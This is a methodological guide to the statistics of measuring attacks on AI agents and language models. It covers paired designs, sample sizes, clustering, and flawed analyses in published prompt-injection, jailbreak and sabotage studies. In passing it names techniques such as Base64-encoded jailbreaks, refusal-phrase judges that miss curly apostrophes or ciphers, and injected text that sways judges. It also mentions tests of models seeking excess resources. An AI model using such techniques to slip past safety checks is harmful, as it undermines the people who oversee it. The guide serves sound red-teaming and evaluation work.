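Adding terms to a mixed-effects model can't make up for combinations missing from the design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used an existing set of agent runs to examine whether injections were more dangerous in responses from online services or in local files and memory. Only one attack method in the data used both routes, and only 12 of its 207 task pairs used the local one. After adjusting for attack method and the type of risky behaviour, they obtained an odds ratio of 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02). They concluded that the data could not identify an effect in either direction. Only new runs that combine each method with each route could settle the question.

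### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the evaluator sees the results. The prior keeps estimates finite when every run in a cell passes, and makes an estimated standard deviation of zero less likely when there are few groups. The evaluator can then use the resulting posterior distribution to calculate an interval for the attack's effect in percentage points.

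*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such analyses. They are intended for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated runs within tasks within subject areas, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results. In one example, the researchers tested four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, repeating each task about ten times per model and setting. On most tasks, the agents passed every time or failed every time. For these data, the researchers proposed a beta-binomial model, in which each task's success rate comes from a distribution that can put most of its weight near 0 and 1.

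The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. For several of their standard deviations, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Using this prior for the random attack effect would nearly assume that the attack does equal damage everywhere. It would be even less suitable for the variation in difficulty among the web tasks, where the clean results imply a standard deviation of about 4. A prior with a scale of 1 or more would allow the attack effect to vary substantially. The evaluator can simulate runs from the priors alone to check that the pass rates are believable, then repeat the analysis with a wider prior to see whether the conclusion changes.

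Luettgau and colleagues compare two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, and call the models equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule is risky because a very small study can produce two wide intervals, one inside the other, even when the true difference is large. In a paired study, the rule would also ignore the correlation between clean and attacked runs. An interval for the difference itself avoids both problems.

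The fitting method also affects the intervals. Luettgau and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with four separate simulations and check that the simulations agree. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) does the same in a study of jailbreaks across languages and media. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* uses variational inference, a faster approximation that often makes intervals too narrow. Full sampling is usually practical for the few hundred or few thousand runs in a typical attack study.

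### When an exact test is the better choice

An exact test is preferable when the evaluator mainly wants to know if the attack has any effect, or when results change on only a few tasks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compared ways of controlling an agent's tool calls on 24 AgentDojo tasks. One control changed the attack success rate on three tasks and another on two, giving sign-flip p-values of 0.25 and 0.50, the smallest possible with so few changes. A mixed model would have to estimate an average effect and its variation from those two or three tasks, so any precise answer would come mostly from the model's assumptions.

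*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) also used exact tests on a small set of tasks. Agents had to recover after a tool call timed out, and the error message was either neutral or malicious. Under two versions of the task's wording, the malicious message lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate of valid recoveries by 11.1 percentage points, a net loss of eight among 72 pairs. Because the 72 pairs came from only 24 related tasks, Retinraj ran sign-flip tests on whole clusters alongside the McNemar tests. When the instructions spelled out the recovery steps, all 288 runs of the two models succeeded, so there was no variation in outcomes for a logistic model to estimate effects from.

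## How much pairing reduces the number of runs needed

An evaluator has to decide in advance how many pairs to run. The right number depends on the size of the drop they want to detect and on how much the difference within a pair varies from pair to pair.

### From the discordant share to the number of pairs

With pass-or-fail scores, the difference within a pair is 1 if only the clean run passes, −1 if only the attacked run passes, and 0 if the two runs agree. Let D be the share of discordant pairs and δ the drop in the pass rate, which equals the mean difference. The squared difference is 1 in discordant pairs and 0 in the others, so its mean is D and the variance of the difference is D − δ². With N independent pairs, the standard error of the measured drop is √((D − δ²)/N).

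A drop is significant at the 5% level if it measures at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true drop were exactly that large, half of all experiments would fall short by chance. For 80% power, the true drop has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

Suppose an attack lowers the pass rate from 75% to 70% and 20% of pairs are discordant, with 12.5% losses and 7.5% gains. The evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.1975/0.0025, or about 620 pairs. If the clean and attacked runs used separate sets of tasks, the variance would be 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.3975, and the evaluator would need about 1,250 runs in each condition. Pairing roughly halves the total, from about 2,500 runs to 1,240.

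The table gives the number of pairs for other cases.

| Drop to detect | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,954 | 3,917 | 5,879 | 7,841 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 | 1,248 |
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 | 306 |
| 20 points | impossible | 31 | 51 | 71 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula uses a normal approximation. With 31 pairs and a 20% chance of a loss in each, the expected number of losses is only about six, the fewest that can be significant in an exact test, so the power is about 61%. In the 620-pair example, Connor's 1987 refinement gives 626 pairs, and the exact McNemar test needs about 665 because it is stricter.

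Stricter standards also require more pairs. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number of pairs needed from 620 to 830. An evaluator who plans ten tests and divides the 5% cut-off among them needs 1.7 times as many pairs for each test as a single test at 5% would need.

The discordant share is the hardest input to guess, but comparing clean runs narrows the range. Two clean runs of the web agent in the running example disagree on 14.7% of pairs. If an attack never raises a task's chance of passing, a 5-point drop can increase the discordant share by at most 5 points, to 19.7%. Detecting that drop for this agent would therefore take at most about 610 independent pairs. An attack that raises the chance of passing on some tasks could produce a higher discordant share.

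### The correlation between clean and attacked scores

The same calculation works with the pair correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the clean score and the attacked score across pairs. Written with ρ, the variance formula from the first section is

D − δ² = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2ρ√(Var(A) × Var(B))

When the two pass rates are close, the two variances are almost equal and this simplifies to 2 × Var(A) × (1 − ρ), compared with 2 × Var(A) without pairing. The paired design therefore needs about (1 − ρ) times as many runs as the unpaired design. In the example above, ρ is 0.50, so pairing cuts the number of runs by about half.

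Pairing helps less when an attack makes nearly every run fail, as the first section explained. Kotawala gives the highest possible correlation between paired outcomes for any two pass rates. When the attack lowers the pass rate, this maximum equals 1 divided by the square root of the overall odds ratio. The table applies this formula to an agent that passes 75% of clean runs.

| Attacked pass rate | Highest possible ρ | Largest possible saving in runs |
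|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 57% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 5% |

Reaching these limits would require every task that passes under attack to pass in the clean run too. For the base web agent against Kimi-K3, where the drop is 52 points, ρ could not exceed about 0.32. This matters little in practice, because twenty pairs would usually be enough to detect an effect that large.

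### Measured gains

Kotawala compared how many questions paired and unpaired designs need, using real benchmark results from five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. Each set gave ten pairs of models, for 40 comparisons in all. The unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired design, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The formula 1/(1 − ρ) predicted these ratios closely, and the median corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.53.

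Pairing reduces the number of runs by less in the running example. Of the 9,449 pairs Hashmi and colleagues report across seven versions of the web agent and three trained attackers, 48.9% passed both times, 29.1% were losses, 5.5% were gains and 16.6% failed both times. These shares give a correlation of about 0.31 and a paired variance 0.69 times the unpaired one, so pairing reduces the number of runs needed by about 31%. The result is almost the same for the base agent against Adv v1.

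The two measurements differ because they come from different kinds of comparison. Kotawala compared two models on the same questions. Models with similar training tend to find the same questions hard, and three of the four question sets are multiple-choice tests that the software scores from the model's probabilities, without randomly sampling answers. Even without an attack, two runs of the base web agent have a correlation of only 0.61. The attack lowers this to 0.32 because it widens the gap between the pass rates and disrupts some tasks more than others.

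An evaluator planning an attack study should therefore be careful with rules of thumb from model comparisons. Wang found that for many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models of similar ability is about p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score. This rule assumes a correlation of 0.5. For the web agent, it predicts a variance of 0.188, but the actual variance is 0.301, so an evaluator who relied on it would run only about 60% of the pairs needed.

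### More tasks or more repeats

A budget of 600 pairs could cover 600 tasks once each or 100 tasks six times each. The choice depends on where the variation comes from. Miller set out the formula in 2024:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

There are n tasks, each with K clean runs and K attacked runs. The task noise, ω², is the variance of the attack's true effect across tasks. The answer noise, σ²_A for clean runs and σ²_B for attacked runs, is the variance between repeated runs of the same task. Repeating runs averages out the answer noise but does not reduce the task noise.

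In Miller's example, a benchmark has 198 questions, task noise of 1/9 and answer noise of 1/6 for each model. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Even unlimited repeats would only lower it to 6.6. (The assumptions behind the example actually imply task noise of 1/12, which would make the first two figures 12.9 and 6.8.)

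Wang later found that answer noise is usually larger than task noise on real benchmarks. When different models were compared on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from answer noise was typically more than twice that from task noise, so its variance was more than four times as large. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same saved model on SWE-bench Verified, and the ratio of standard errors was about six. Averaging 36 answers per problem there would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

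Pairing and repeated runs work best together. Without either, two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Wang estimates that this threshold falls to 8 points with either method alone and 2 to 4 points with both. Averaging repeated runs helps less without pairing because differences in difficulty between questions do not cancel.

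Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 left the total noise about the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise dominated at 0.8 and task noise at 0.2. Repeats can remove only answer noise, so they were less useful at the lower temperature.

**When new tasks are available.** Large answer noise might seem to favour repeats, but this is only true once tasks are scarce. Let T be the total number of pairs, so that n = T/K. The variance of the measured drop is then

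(K × ω² + σ²_A + σ²_B) / T

Answer noise contributes the same amount however the evaluator divides the T pairs among tasks, but task noise contributes more as K grows. One pair per task is therefore best whenever new tasks cost nothing extra. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for language models that grade answers. Its measure also includes squared noise terms that shrink faster with repeats, so its best design can include several calls per item.

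The web agent's clean runs have answer noise of 0.073. If its attacked runs are equally noisy, answer noise accounts for 0.147 of the total variance of 0.301, and task noise accounts for the remaining 0.154.

| Design | Standard error | Smallest drop detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tasks, one pair each | 4.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 150 tasks, three pairs each | 3.7 points | 10.3 points |
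| 450 different tasks, one pair each | 2.6 points | 7.2 points |

For a claim about tasks in general, tripling the runs on the same 150 tasks achieves less than half the improvement that adding 300 new tasks would. If the evaluator cares only about these 150 tasks, task noise doesn't matter and repeated runs help as much as new tasks would.

New tasks often do cost something, because a person has to write and check them. If preparing a task costs as much as c pairs of runs, the best number of pairs per task is

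K = √(c × (σ²_A + σ²_B) / ω²)

If answer noise and task noise are equal, and preparing a task takes the same resources as running nine pairs, the best K is three. With Wang's answer-to-task noise ratio of six on SWE-bench Verified, it would be 18. Every task needs at least one pair, so K is one whenever the calculation gives less than one.

An evaluator who has run out of tasks can vary other parts of the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided an MMLU evaluation budget among new questions, new prompt wordings and repeated answers. About 80% of the variance came from the questions, so its method added questions first and moved on to new wordings once it had used all 200. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving at that point. These results are for the score itself, and task noise is usually a smaller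 share of the variance in a paired difference. In an attack study, the equivalent of a new prompt wording is a new version of the injection, which also makes the result less dependent on one text.

**Giving noisy tasks more runs.** Repeats are most useful on tasks whose results vary between runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes running every question a few times, estimating the standard deviation of each question's score, and dividing the remaining runs among the questions in proportion to those standard deviations. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

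*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that errors in a small pilot's estimates can make the method worse than using equal numbers of runs. The web agent's three clean runs gave the same result on 117 of the 150 tasks, so the estimated standard deviation for those tasks is zero and the rule would assign them no further runs. But a task with an 80% pass rate has a 51% chance of passing three times in a row. Setting a minimum number of extra runs for every task reduces the risk of stopping too early on such tasks.

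In an experiment with only one task, all the measurable noise is answer noise, and it can be large. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave several coding agents the same machine-learning task. When they compared combinations of agent and model using three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28–44% of the time. They estimate that distinguishing the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each. They also cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 complete runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36. The benchmark figures account only for answer noise, so they apply to those 500 problems and not to software problems in general.

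### Clusters and the design effect

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. If they fall into clusters, such as tasks that share an injected text, the evaluator multiplies the required number of pairs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the average number of pairs in a cluster and r is the correlation between the paired differences within a cluster. If 30 tasks share each injection and r is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, and the earlier example needs about 2,400 pairs instead of 620.

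However many tasks the evaluator adds to each injection, J clusters are equivalent to at most J/r independent pairs. With r = 0.1, thirty injections are equivalent to at most 300 pairs, and the evaluator would need more than 62 injections to match 620.

Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. A comparison counted as unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Four of the nine comparisons were unresolved when questions were treated as independent, and six when the 14 subjects were treated as clusters.

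| Comparison | Gap (points) | Correlation within subjects | Design effect | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th | 6.61 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5th and 6th | 1.88 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 5,786 | 39,009 |

The gap between the fourth and fifth models was large but came mainly from particular subjects, so a different set of subjects might have produced a very different gap. When Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects, at least 5 comparisons were unresolved in 99.9% of the samples.

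The result depends on how the analyst defines a cluster. Splitting each subject in half left 5 comparisons unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all 9 unresolved. Random groups gave the original 4, as expected. The analyst needs to adjust for subject only when making claims about subjects beyond these 14. In an attack study, the evaluator has the same choice to make about injected texts and should make it before calculating the sample size.

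### A calculator error that halves the sample

Many power calculators handle only unpaired designs. Multiplying their answer by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing can give half the correct number.

In Kotawala's example, the pass rates are 65% and 60%, ρ is 0.30, and the paired formula gives 1,028 pairs for 80% power. A formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook on power gives 736 runs, which multiplied by 1 − ρ, or 0.7, is 515. That is too few because the formula includes the variance of only one condition, as if the evaluator were comparing a measured pass rate with a known, fixed number, while a paired difference contains the noise of both conditions. A calculator that includes both variances gives 1,471 runs per condition, which multiplied by 0.7 is 1,030, almost the same as the paired formula's result. An evaluator who ran 515 pairs expecting 80% power would have only about 51%.

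Kotawala lists the two-sample function in R's pwr package among the tools that return the smaller number, but the package's guide, the *pwr vignette*, contradicts this. For pass rates of 55% and 50%, it shows the function returning 1,565 per group, which accounts for the variance in both conditions. The package's one-sample function returns the halved number. Evaluators can check any other calculator with the same inputs. If it returns about 780, the evaluator has to double the answer before multiplying by 1 − ρ.

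A similar mistake is possible with graded scores, because a power calculator for the paired t-test takes the standard deviation of the differences. If the evaluator knows only the standard deviation of scores across tasks in one condition, the right input is that number multiplied by √(2(1 − ρ)). Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 20 points in both conditions and ρ is 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 20, and detecting a 5-point drop takes about 126 pairs. If the evaluator instead knows the standard deviation between repeated runs of one task, the *pwr vignette* multiplies it by √2, which is correct only if the attack has the same effect on every task.

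### Estimating power from a pilot study

Formulas become awkward when a design has clusters, unequal repeats or an exact test. Simulation can handle all of these by repeating the planned analysis on artificial experiments built from a small pilot:

1. Run about 50 tasks, each at least twice without the attack and once with it. If tasks come in clusters, include whole clusters.
2. Choose the smallest drop that would matter in practice. The pilot's own drop is a poor choice because it is so uncertain. With 50 pairs and 20% discordant, its standard error is about 6 points.
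3. Adjust the pilot data to show the chosen drop. If the pilot's drop was 15 points and the target is 5, pick two-thirds of the pairs at random and replace the attacked result with the spare clean result. If the pilot's drop was too small, turn some attacked passes into failures at random.
4. Draw N tasks from the pilot with replacement, or whole clusters if there are any, and treat each draw as a new task or cluster. Repeat step 3 for each draw, then run the planned test.
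5. Repeat step 4 2,000 times. The share of significant results estimates the power to within about 2 points.
6. Increase N until the power reaches 80%.
7. Replace every attacked result with a spare clean one and run the simulation again. The share of significant results is now the false-alarm rate, which should be close to 5% or below.

Kotawala used a simpler version of this procedure to check the sample-size formula. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, the formula gave the number of questions needed for 80% power. Kotawala then drew that many questions from the real results 1,000 times and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the gap in 79.6% to 82.7% of samples.

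A pilot with only two or three runs per task is a poor basis for simulating a design with many repeats. The simulation treats a task that passed both its runs as one that always passes, so it understates answer noise and overstates task noise. Wang corrects for this by estimating the answer noise within each task and subtracting its share from the variance of the task averages. Without the correction, estimates of task noise on MATH500 from five answers per question had a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

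Wang also warns against estimating answer noise from each run's overall score. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on individual questions. For the web agent, the three clean totals of 114, 110 and 113 give an answer noise of 0.029, less than half the 0.073 estimated from the task-level results.

The simulation can't remove the uncertainty in the pilot. If 10 of 50 pilot pairs are discordant, the 95% interval for the true discordant share is 10% to 34%, so detecting a 5-point drop could take from about 310 to 1,050 pairs. An evaluator can plan for the upper end of this range or run a larger pilot to narrow it.

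## Mistakes in published and homemade analyses

A well-matched experiment can still give a wrong answer if the analysis ignores the matching, drops runs that should be kept, or stops when the results look favorable. These mistakes can exaggerate or hide an attack's effect. In several of the published cases below, the main conclusion still holds after correction.

### Unpaired tests on matched prompts

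The Mann–Whitney test compares two independent samples by ranking all the scores together and checking whether one sample tends to rank higher. If both samples come from the same prompts, the test ignores which scores share a prompt and treats differences in prompt difficulty as noise. The p-value is then usually too high, so the test misses real effects.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, used this test, which ignores pairing, to examine whether the attack success rate depends on how the prompt is put together. They took 520 harmful requests and seven open models, switched elements such as a safety reminder or a jailbreak on and off, and had a judge grade each reply from 1 to 5. Any two configurations of the same model therefore give 520 pairs, one for each request. Their main finding was that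 small changes to the prompt can shift attack success. With one Mistral model, for example, encoding the requests in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) raised the success rate from 22.9% to 85.2%. Ignoring the pairing normally makes significance harder to reach, so this criticism doesn't undermine the main finding, but it does make their non-significant results less secure. A sign-flip test or Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the changes within pairs, would have used the pairing.

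Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 jailbreak prompts to seven models and compared every pair of models with a Mann–Whitney test. That test ignores the pairing of results by prompt, which matters when comparing two models just as it does when comparing clean and attacked runs. Their main judge rated 65 of Gemma2-9B's replies and 50 of Phi-4-14B's replies harmful, and an unpaired test gives p = 0.11. The prompts belong to five types of jailbreak, and because some types work far better than others on both models, the two models' results have a correlation of at least about 0.31. If the correlation were no higher than that, the models would differ on about 61 prompts, and McNemar's test would give p = 0.056. If they differed on 58 or fewer, the result would be significant at the 0.05 level.

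### Keeping only the tasks that passed when clean

Evaluators often drop the tasks that an agent fails without an attack, since an attack can't make those results worse. But the agent passed some of the remaining tasks by luck, and it may fail them next time whatever the attacker does. In the running example, 39.8% of the base agent's clean passes failed against Adv v1. Because 9.8% would have failed on a clean rerun anyway, attributing the whole 39.8% to the attack overstates its effect.

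The filter distorts a significance test even more. It keeps only pairs whose clean run passed, so no pair can show a gain, and McNemar's test compares the number of losses with a number of gains that is always zero. Even if the attack did nothing, about 33 of the 337 clean passes would fail the second time, and the exact test would give p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Keeping every task avoids the problem and gives the 23.8-point drop reported in the first section. An evaluator who wants to measure the damage on tasks the agent can usually do may instead subtract the rerun failure rate, which gives 39.8 − 9.8 = 30.0 points. The same correction matters when comparing agents. Hashmi and colleagues report that 30.6% of the fully trained agent's clean passes failed against the same attacker. That agent passed 108 tasks under all three seeds and failed 15 under all three, which implies a rerun failure rate of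 7.4% and leaves 23.2 points. Part of the gap between 39.8% and 30.6% therefore arises because the trained agent is more consistent, with or without an attacker.

A stricter screening rule reduces the bias but does not remove it. In its repeated-call experiments, *Decision Hijacking* required a safe choice in at least three of five clean calls. If an agent passes a task half the time, screening on a single run admits the task half the time, and its clean pass rate then looks like 100%. The three-of-five rule also admits the task half the time, but the five screening runs then average a 69% pass rate. Only a fresh set of clean runs would show the true 50%. The rule introduced no selection bias in *Decision Hijacking*, because all 510 cases qualified.

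The same study also addressed a related problem, the bias that comes from selecting attacks by their results. After its optimiser had chosen the best text for each case, the experimenters tested that text with five fresh calls and ignored the scores from the search. One case met the success criterion partway through the search but failed it at the end, which suggests that a single good score can easily mislead.

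### Reading a non-significant result as proof of safety

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* added a reviewer and a fixer to its chain of coding agents, found no significant drop from sabotage after correction for multiple tests, and concluded that this stage "neutralizes the attack in a statistical sense". The data support that conclusion well for the largest Qwen model, where sabotage broke only one solution in 164. For the Gemma models, the tests mostly show that 164 problems are too few to tell whether sabotage still had an effect. Correcting for multiple tests also favours this kind of claim, because it makes significance harder to reach. That guards against false claims that an attack works, but it also makes it easier to conclude that an attack has no effect when it does.

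An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a drop as large as the margin and a gain as large as the margin, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each side has its own 5% error rate.)

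The table applies a margin of 5 percentage points to four of the comparisons with the fixer, using Agresti–Min intervals. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* set no margin, so the 5-point margin is only an illustration.

| Model, with fixer | Broken | Repaired | p-value | 90% interval for the drop | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.8 to 2.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 3-27B | 6 | 2 | 0.289 | −0.5 to 5.4 | No |
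| Gemma 3-12B | 11 | 3 | 0.057 | 1.0 to 8.6 | No |
| Gemma 3-4B | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 1.0 to 6.2 | No |

If the attack has no average effect, 80% power requires about 8.6 × D/Δ² pairs, where D is the share of pairs that are discordant and Δ is the margin. The web agent's clean runs disagree 14.7% of the time, so ruling out a 5-point change would take about 500 independent pairs. A set of 164 problems is large enough for this margin only if at most about eight pairs are discordant.

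In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) set a margin of 0.3 rating points in advance. The study compared ordinary and compressed versions of a language model on 220 prompts, with a judge rating each reply from 1 to 7. A version with 4-bit weights met the 0.3-point standard, and one with 3-bit weights did not. Kaplan also calculated that narrowing the interval from ±0.11 to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

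*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a follow-up, adapted the method to safety. Kaplan trained a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers in the training data. One set of test questions asked whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needed. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's rate of acceptable answers was within 3 points of its rate after training on correct advice alone. Kaplan calls the 3 points an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference. Kaplan also uses 5 points as a reference margin, but reports not having fixed it before the measurements. An evaluator who picks a margin after seeing the interval can always find one that fits, but because the paper reports the bound, readers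 can compare it with their own margin.

A finding of equivalence also holds only under the conditions tested. When Kaplan switched off the same model's step-by-step reasoning, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points below that of the model trained on correct advice.

### Comparing two verdicts on a defence

An attack effect that is significant without a defence but not significant with it doesn't prove that the defence works. Two Gemma models in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* show this pattern, but the evidence behind it is very different for each model.

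Adding the reviewer and fixer changed these models' clean scores by at most one problem, so a rise in the sabotaged score means less damage. For Gemma 3-12B, the sabotaged chain solved 129 problems, up from 93. Even in the least favourable case, where the new stage repaired 71 solutions and broke 35, p is below 0.001, so the stage clearly helped. For Gemma 3-4B, the total rose from 90 to 97. Seven repairs and no new failures would give p = 0.016, while nine repairs and two new failures would give p = 0.065. The totals fit either case, but a McNemar test on the two sets of sabotaged runs would show which p-value is right.

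Comparing only whether results are statistically significant can also make a good defence look useless. On a very large benchmark, a defence might prevent nine-tenths of the damage and still leave a statistically significant drop.

### Dropping runs that crash or go unanswered

Excluding runs that stalled because of an attack hides part of the attack's effect. Against the hosted attacker Kimi-K3, 28.3% of the base web agent's runs used all 12 actions without sending a final message. Hashmi and colleagues included these runs and measured a completion rate of 23.0%. Assuming none of these runs passed, excluding them would have raised the rate to 32.1% and reduced the measured drop from 52 points to about 43.

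In one experiment in Kaplan's drift study, the prompt included 100 earlier medical exchanges in which the model seemed to have given harmful advice. The model then answered 194 of 240 new medical questions, none of them harmfully, and ran out of tokens on the other 46. The harmful share of all 240 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 19% (46/240). The unanswered questions are also a result, because the model answered all 240 when the prompt contained correct advice instead. This shows that the harmful examples affected the model even though its completed answers did not change.

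Retrying can hide an effect too. In the main experiments, when the reasoning model used up its tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. After training with three-quarters harmful advice, the measured drift was 1.2 points in those experiments and 4.4 points in a later one that cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. Kaplan suspects that the model drifts more when it reasons longest and that discarding those attempts hid part of the drift, but the evidence is exploratory and the intervals overlap.

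For task completion, the simplest rule is to count a run as a failure if the agent caused it to stop, and to repeat both runs in the pair if the infrastructure did. If any runs are still missing, bounds like the ones Du's exclusions allowed show whether those runs could change the result.

Missing data can also leave the two averages covering different models or tasks. In its per-task results, *INFUSE* averages attack success over as many as 19 models but clean performance over 18, because the clean baseline for Claude 3 Haiku was unavailable. The benchmark discloses this, but a reader who wants to subtract one average from the other should first remove that model from the attack average. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, uses software that guards against such gaps. It calculates an overall score for the adaptive attacks only if each of the 80 planned combinations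 of task and injection appears exactly once.

### Judges that are wrong or change their minds

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real passes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures, in both clean and attacked runs. Every true difference is then multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a 20-point drop shows up as 16 points. Equal error rates can't create an effect where none exists, but error rates that differ between clean and attacked runs can.

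Niloy and Rahaman found an effect of this kind in their own data. Their first judge counted a reply as a successful jailbreak if it had at least 50 characters and contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the replies, gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The list contained only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the successes the first judge counted for Llama-3.1-8B were refusals with curly ones. These account for nearly 20 points of the 24-point gap between the models.

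The first judge also shared a weakness with the refusal-phrase check that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Some jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher or scrambled spelling, and the judge often counted a confused reply as a success because the reply contained no refusal.

Once the evaluator knows the judge's error rates in each condition, rearranging the earlier formula for the expected measured rate gives a corrected estimate:

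true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the web agent's judge accepts 95% of real passes (TPR) in both conditions but wrongly accepts 5% of failures (FPR) in clean runs and 15% in attacked runs, because the injected text sometimes affects the judge too. The measured pass rates of 74.9% and 51.1% would then correspond to true rates of 77.7% and 45.1%. The true drop would be 32.5 points, and the judge's errors would have reduced the measured drop to 23.8. These error rates are invented. Real estimates would be uncertain, and the confidence interval for the drop should include that uncertainty.

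A judge that samples its verdicts at random can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods using Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge. They requested ten verdicts on each jailbreak prompt and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, compared with using a single verdict, in the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tried. With the judge's temperature at zero, the rate did not change, so the whole decline came from the judge's random sampling. Some test sets had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 points.

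Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict success rates are inflated. Their rule, which requires every verdict to be "harmful", suits an attacker who needs a prompt to work every time, but it can only lower the rate. If a judge calls a reply harmful 90% of the time, ten independent verdicts will all be "harmful" only 35% of the time. For a paired comparison, random disagreement between verdicts mainly adds noise, which the evaluator can reduce by averaging several verdicts or setting the judge's temperature to zero. A judge at temperature zero can still be wrong, and will repeat the same error every time. The evaluator has to use the same method for every run, because rejudging only the surprising results biases them towards what the evaluator expected.

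### Testing many comparisons without correction

Twenty independent tests of attacks that do nothing have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Niloy and Rahaman ran 21 tests, one for each pair of models, and said they did not correct for multiple comparisons because the work was exploratory. They found 14 significant differences. If all the models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce about one, so most of the 14 are probably real, though the weakest may be due to chance.

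The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method relaxes the cut-off after each significant result and stops at the first result that isn't significant. It never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

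The choice of method makes a difference in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, which has ten comparisons without a fixer under the more elaborate of its two prompt styles. The four smallest p-values are below 0.00001 and the three largest are 1. The table shows the other three, with the cut-off for each method.

| Rank | Model | Broken | Repaired | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
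|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Qwen 3.5-2B | 22 | 5 | 0.0011 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Qwen 3.5-4B | 24 | 9 | 0.0090 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Gemma 3-4B | 16 | 32 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

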